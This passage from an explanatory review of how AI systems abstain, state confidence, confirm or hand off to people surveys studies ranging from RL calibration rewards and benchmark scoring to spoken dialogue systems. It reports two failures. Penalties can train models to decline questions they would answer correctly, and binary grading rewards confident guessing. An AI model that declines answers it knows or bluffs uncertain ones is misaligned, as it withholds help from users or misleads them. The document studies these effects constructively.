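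The judge also requires running a second large model, while RLCR only makes the response longer. The RLCR model kept most of its improvement in calibration when told to skip the written analysis of its own doubt. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### When training silences answers the model knows

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model decline questions that it would get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0. Answering then beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 82%. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, answering gains 0.7 points on average on the easy half and loses 3.4 on the hard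 half. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model to answer less, and because the same network handles all the questions, it answers fewer easy ones too.

The model could later relearn to answer the easy ones, but the training signal disappears. If s is the probability of answering a question, then the push on the model's tendency to answer is:

push = s(1 − s) × (average payoff of answering − β × drift)

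Drift is how far the tendency has moved from the original model's, and is negative if the model now answers less. The term with β is a common safeguard that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. But both terms are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The pull is therefore very weak when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when the safeguard is needed.

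Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions from a group it usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. A version with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

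The average reward rises during the collapse because silence scores 0 and the model began below 0. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would think training was going well.

The common practice of dividing rewards by their spread within each group also removes the effect of the penalty's size once answers are rare. If seven of eight responses are abstentions and the eighth is wrong, the wrong one gets an adjusted reward of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. As a result, the model learns a 50% threshold whatever the developer intended.

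Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, so dividing by the spread did not change the intended threshold, and answering may have earned a positive reward on average in their training data. The second reason may not apply to every run, because without documents, Qwen2.5-7B began by answering 48.1% of test questions like those used in training wrong and 30.6% right. After training it still answered about a third of them, and 74% of those answers were right. Che and colleagues had their model use its first token to choose between answering and declining, and they did not test refusals in free text.

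Their remedy resembles RLCR. The model always answers and gives a confidence, and the threshold is applied only after training. They recommend giving correctness more weight in the reward than the Brier score. With equal weights, the average reward is p², where p is the probability of a right answer. The slope of p² is zero at p = 0, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets no training signal to improve. With double weight on right answers, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, a probe read this confidence from the network's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would state it reliably in words.

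### Does grading teach models to guess?

Even if these rewards work, commercial models still guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame the way developers measure progress, an argument they first published in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

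OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* traces hallucinations to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn a pattern such as spelling from many examples, but it has no way to predict a birthday it has never seen. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once in its training data. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but grading discourages declining. Better accuracy won't remove the problem, because some questions have no available answer, but the paper calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain.

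A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect of grading:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers counted, it answered nearly everything, and its accuracy rose 5.8 points to 21.8%. The extra answers covered about 62% of the questions, but only about 9% of those answers were right, so very few of its earlier abstentions had been needless.

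Word error rate creates a similar incentive in speech recognition, because leaving out a doubtful word counts as an error, just as getting it wrong does. Huang and colleagues point out that the measure is based on the assumption that a recogniser must transcribe everything. Speech engineers had other measures that rewarded rejection, such as false acceptance rates and NIST's penalty for false alarms.

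Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each test question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above 75%. The same test can use several thresholds, including zero, which is equivalent to scoring by ordinary accuracy. A model then has to adjust to the stated threshold, and can't get the best score by always guessing or always declining.

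Tan and colleagues show that this proposal is closely related to the reward for accurate confidence. Such a test could score a model at every threshold t from 0 to 1, with the model answering whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns the sum of these weights from 0 to q, which is 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer loses q². These are the RLCR rewards, so RLCR in effect trains a model for all thresholds at once.

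One objection to the proposal is that real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could do well on the test and still answer too often or too rarely in ordinary use. Another is that scoring responses only as right, wrong or abstained leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912". Che and colleagues accept the penalty as a rule for deciding when to answer, but their experiments suggest that using it directly as a training reward is risky.

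We also don't know how much benchmarks contribute to guessing. The argument shows that developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how much that reason influences them. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered the model's accuracy score.

### How recent models score when errors count

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA. The first three columns come from plain questions, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores. For the last two columns, they told the models in the prompt that abstaining was worth half as much as a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. For the final column, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent.

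| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty of 1 | Score when told | Score when told, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

On plain questions, Claude abstained on about a third and the other models on 7% or fewer. Claude had the lowest accuracy but moved ahead of GPT-5 and Grok once errors were penalized. When told to answer everything, it got 46% right, so it could have correctly answered roughly a quarter of the questions it had declined. Guessing on all the declined questions would lower its score if each error had a penalty of 1, but raise it if errors had no penalty.

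Although the consistency check only filters finished answers, it improved every model that had been given the scoring rules. On plain questions it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the weakness was widespread in the generation before them. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. At least 33 of the more than 36 public models scored below zero on it. Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9, equivalent to confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%. The four models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the consistency check all scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering.

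## What should happen after a rejection?

The scoring rules in these tests give every abstention the same value, but an abstention's value to a user depends on what happens next. After the system rejects a request for a conference room, the caller still needs the room, so the rejection helps only if the conversation can recover.

### Accept, confirm or reject

Dialogue researchers distinguish misunderstandings, in which the system gets the wrong meaning from an utterance (a caller asks for Thursday and it books Tuesday), from non-understandings, in which it gets no usable meaning. A system that rejects a doubtful utterance deliberately creates a non-understanding to avoid a possible misunderstanding. In RoomLine, the room-booking system described earlier, 13.5% of users' turns led to misunderstandings and 17.0% to non-understandings (Bohus, 2007, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational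 Spoken Language Interfaces*).

Instead of accepting or rejecting an output, a system can confirm it with the caller. It can do this explicitly, by asking "Did you say Thursday?" and waiting for an answer, or implicitly, by saying "Thursday. What time would you like?" and carrying on unless the caller objects. A typical system used three fixed confidence thresholds to choose between accepting the output, confirming it implicitly, confirming it explicitly and rejecting it, in order of decreasing confidence.

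Fixed thresholds ignore what each response costs. Paek and Horvitz, in *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, instead choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = sum over h of P(h) · u(a, h)

Here h is a possible state of the world, such as "the user gave this command" or "the system overheard someone else", and u is the value of taking the action in that state. Mishearing "yes" does little harm if the question was "Would you like to view the next email message?" but a lot if it was whether to wipe a computer and reinstall its operating system, so the system has more reason to confirm the answer to the second question.

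### A worked example

Paek and Horvitz had people set the utilities with sliders. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, estimated costs from recorded conversations instead. Sixteen people used a system that guides pedestrians through a simulated city and works out where they are by asking what they can see. Skantze measured cost as the total number of syllables spoken by the user and the system, because this best predicted user satisfaction.

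Suppose the system recognizes "I can see a mailbox". A typical detail takes 15 syllables to obtain and rules out 33.6% of the user's possible positions, while a mailbox rules out 78.2%. The mailbox therefore narrows down the position as much as log(1 − 0.782) / log(1 − 0.336) = 3.7 typical details, so replacing it after a false rejection takes about 56 syllables. If the system wrongly accepts "mailbox", there is a 78.2% chance that it rules out the true position and has to start again, which takes 97 syllables, so a false acceptance adds 76 syllables on average.

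Confirmation can fail too. Users didn't confirm 33% of correct details when the system asked, and they left 82% of errors uncorrected after an implicit confirmation. With these failures included, the costs are:

| Response | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Average cost at 60% confidence | Cheapest response when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 75.9 | 30.3 | Above 83% |
| Confirm implicitly | 2.1 | 65.4 | 27.4 | 76% to 83% |
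| Confirm explicitly | 21.8 | 4.1 | 14.7 | 11% to 76% |
| Reject | 55.8 | 0 | 33.5 | Below 11% |

If a system is 60% confident that it heard "mailbox" and can only accept or reject the word, it would accept, which would add an average of 30.3 syllables to the conversation. Asking "A mailbox?" halves that number. The best response also depends on which detail the user gives. If the user mentions a two-storey building, which rules out only 11.8% of positions, confirmation is never worth the effort, and the system should accept the detail above 71% confidence and reject it below. If the user names a destination, a mistake adds about 262 syllables, so the system should ask for explicit confirmation between 47% and 96% confidence.

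Skantze did not test these thresholds in a working system. New thresholds would also change the conversations on which the estimate is based, so a designer would have to repeat it. The high failure rates may be partly due to the system's short prompts, which many users didn't recognise as requests for confirmation.

### Which responses help a conversation recover?

After a non-understanding, a system has to choose what to say next. Bohus compared ten options on RoomLine, using the conversations from the threshold study. For half of the participants, the system picked an option at random each time it failed to understand. The table shows how often it then understood the user's next turn correctly.

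| System's response | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Summarise progress and give sample answers | 58.5% |
| Briefly give sample answers | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and give sample answers | 48.6% |
| Ask the user to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeat the question in more detail | 37.7% |
| Say that it didn't understand | 35.7% |
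| Ask the user to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three are not statistically significant. RoomLine might move on by suggesting a particular room instead of continuing to ask whether the user wanted a small or large one. This option is available only where the system has another way to reach the same goal. Its score is inflated because the measure doesn't count the unanswered question against it, but it also came first when Bohus took account of the details acquired and the time spent. The long summary dropped from second place to seventh on that measure.

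For the other participants, Bohus listened to the calls and chose among the same ten options. Non-native speakers in this group completed 57.4% of their bookings, compared with 31.6% under random choice, while native speakers completed 85.2% in both groups. Asking the user to repeat worked 53.0% of the time when Bohus chose it, compared with 33.7% when it was chosen at random. Repeating can help if a noise such as a slamming door caused the rejection, but not if the caller's phrase is outside the grammar. Working out why confidence is low, as Williams and Renals proposed, can therefore help a system choose a response as well as decide whether to reject.

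A program doesn't have a human listener's understanding of the call, so this experiment doesn't show how well a program could choose. However, Bohus also had a public bus information system learn from its own calls which responses tended to work, and it recovered significantly more often than with hand-written rules.

### When speaking clearly makes things worse

After non-understandings in the random group, users rephrased about 45% of the time and repeated themselves about 20%. Even when RoomLine asked them to repeat, only 31% of their responses were exact repetitions. Rephrasing was not significantly more successful than repeating.

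People also change how they speak when they correct a computer's errors. *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998) summarises earlier experiments in which people's speech became 12% longer, with 92% more pauses, and the pauses were 75% longer. When the computer made errors often, speakers also pronounced consonants more carefully.

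When users try to speak more clearly after an error, their exaggerated speech is easier for people to understand, but it differs from the ordinary speech on which developers trained their recognisers. *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog* (Levow, 1998) found that these attempts lowered recognition accuracy. One rejection can therefore cause another, as the caller speaks more carefully still and the recogniser does even worse. Not every recogniser has this weakness, since the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking did slightly better on exaggerated speech than on normal speech.

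Paek and Horvitz's method can account for this problem by raising the penalty for asking again each time. It can also use the failed attempts as evidence. Suppose a recogniser gives "Austin" 60% and "Boston" 40%, asks the caller to repeat, and gets the same result. A system that treats each attempt separately still gives "Austin" 60%. If the two names were equally likely in advance and the recordings are independent evidence, the combined odds for "Austin" are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

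### Asking and searching

A language model can also ask for clarification, which works best when the user knows the missing information. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable as written. One of these was "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. The models asked for clarification or otherwise withheld a direct answer on only 27.7% of the questions with missing context. They correctly answered 73.8% of comparable questions that included the context. Asking the user could therefore prevent many errors, although the study did not test what happens when a user replies.

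Searching helps when the missing information is in a document. Xie and colleagues gave the same models a search tool:

| Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions: declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

Cost is measured in generated tokens, with each input token counting as a quarter of one and each search as 500. Declining an unanswerable question counts as a correct response. Since answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, the overall share of correct responses rose only from 55.1% to 58.3%, while the cost per correct response doubled. A service with few unanswerable questions would benefit more. When o4-mini could search up to 19 times, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining.

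One likely reason is that documents rarely mention that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign of this. The models declined at least 89% of these questions when every relevant document pointed to the lack of an answer, and at most 20% when every one seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since documents are more likely to point out obvious problems. Adding artificial documents that pointed to the lack of an answer to the collection raised the abstention rate by only 3.6 points.

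Prompting six of the models to consider abstaining helped more. They declined 60.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, and their cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, are no longer current, but the result suggests it is worth checking whether a question has an answer before searching for one.

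### Do readers notice expressed doubt?

A model can also answer and express doubt, which is useful only if readers respond to it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people. In the first, participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own probability. The table compares the discrimination of the two:

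| Model and questions | Model's probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers did little better than chance, although the models had useful information about their own errors. Readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, so errors were more common than in an ordinary sample.

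In the second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though long explanations did not help them spot errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and the expression of doubt, but this difference is too small to show that shorter was better.

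The phrases in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of phrases that do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the model's accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them had no specialist knowledge. A reader who can consult a reference book or an expert would benefit more from the warning.

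### What a user can correct

A caller who asked for Thursday and hears "Tuesday" knows at once that the system is wrong, though the caller may still fail to correct it, as Skantze found. But someone who asks a language model where a chemist was born usually can't tell whether the answer "Riga" is right. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

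Confirmation therefore has a narrower use with language models. "Do you mean the country or the US state?" is useful because the user knows the answer. But if the user has asked where someone was born, "Was she born in Riga?" doesn't help, because the user can't confirm it.

Repetition is also less useful with a language model than with a speech recogniser. A caller who repeats "Austin" gives the recogniser a new recording, which may be free of the noise that spoiled the first. Asking a language model the same question again produces another sample based on the same evidence. A different answer can reveal uncertainty, but some errors recur in every sample, as Tan and colleagues found. New evidence must come from elsewhere, such as a detail the user adds, a document or another person.

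### Passing the case to a person

Many telephone systems transfer a caller after a fixed number of failures. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) looked for a better rule, using about 60,000 calls to a Microsoft system that connected callers to employees by name. The system recognised a name in the directory and transferred the call in 45% of cases. Callers asked for an operator in 25% and hung up in 13%. In most of the rest, the system passed the call to an operator after reaching its limit on mistakes or classifying the name as not in the directory.

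Under their rule, the system transfers a caller as soon as continuing with the machine would take longer, on average, than getting help from an operator. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of connecting a caller in another 20 seconds, and a 40% chance of transferring the call to an operator after 30 seconds. If an operator takes 60 seconds to help, continuing takes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (30 + 60) = 48 seconds on average, so the caller should stay with the machine. If an operator takes only 20 seconds, continuing takes 32 seconds on average, so the system should transfer the call immediately.

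In simulations based on recorded calls, the rule shortened calls on average. The simulations assumed that operators always solve the problem and that extra transfers don't lengthen the queue. Horvitz and Paek describe a fuller version that includes callers' frustration, operators' pay and the loss of callers who hang up.

A service built on a language model could use the same comparison, but it would need a different way to predict failure. The telephone system predicted failure from confidence scores and visible signs of trouble, such as repeated attempts to give a name. A false answer that reads well may produce no such signs. A patient who is told a plausible but wrong dose has no reason to ask for a pharmacist, so the service has to start the transfer itself, based on the model's confidence and the harm a mistake could do.
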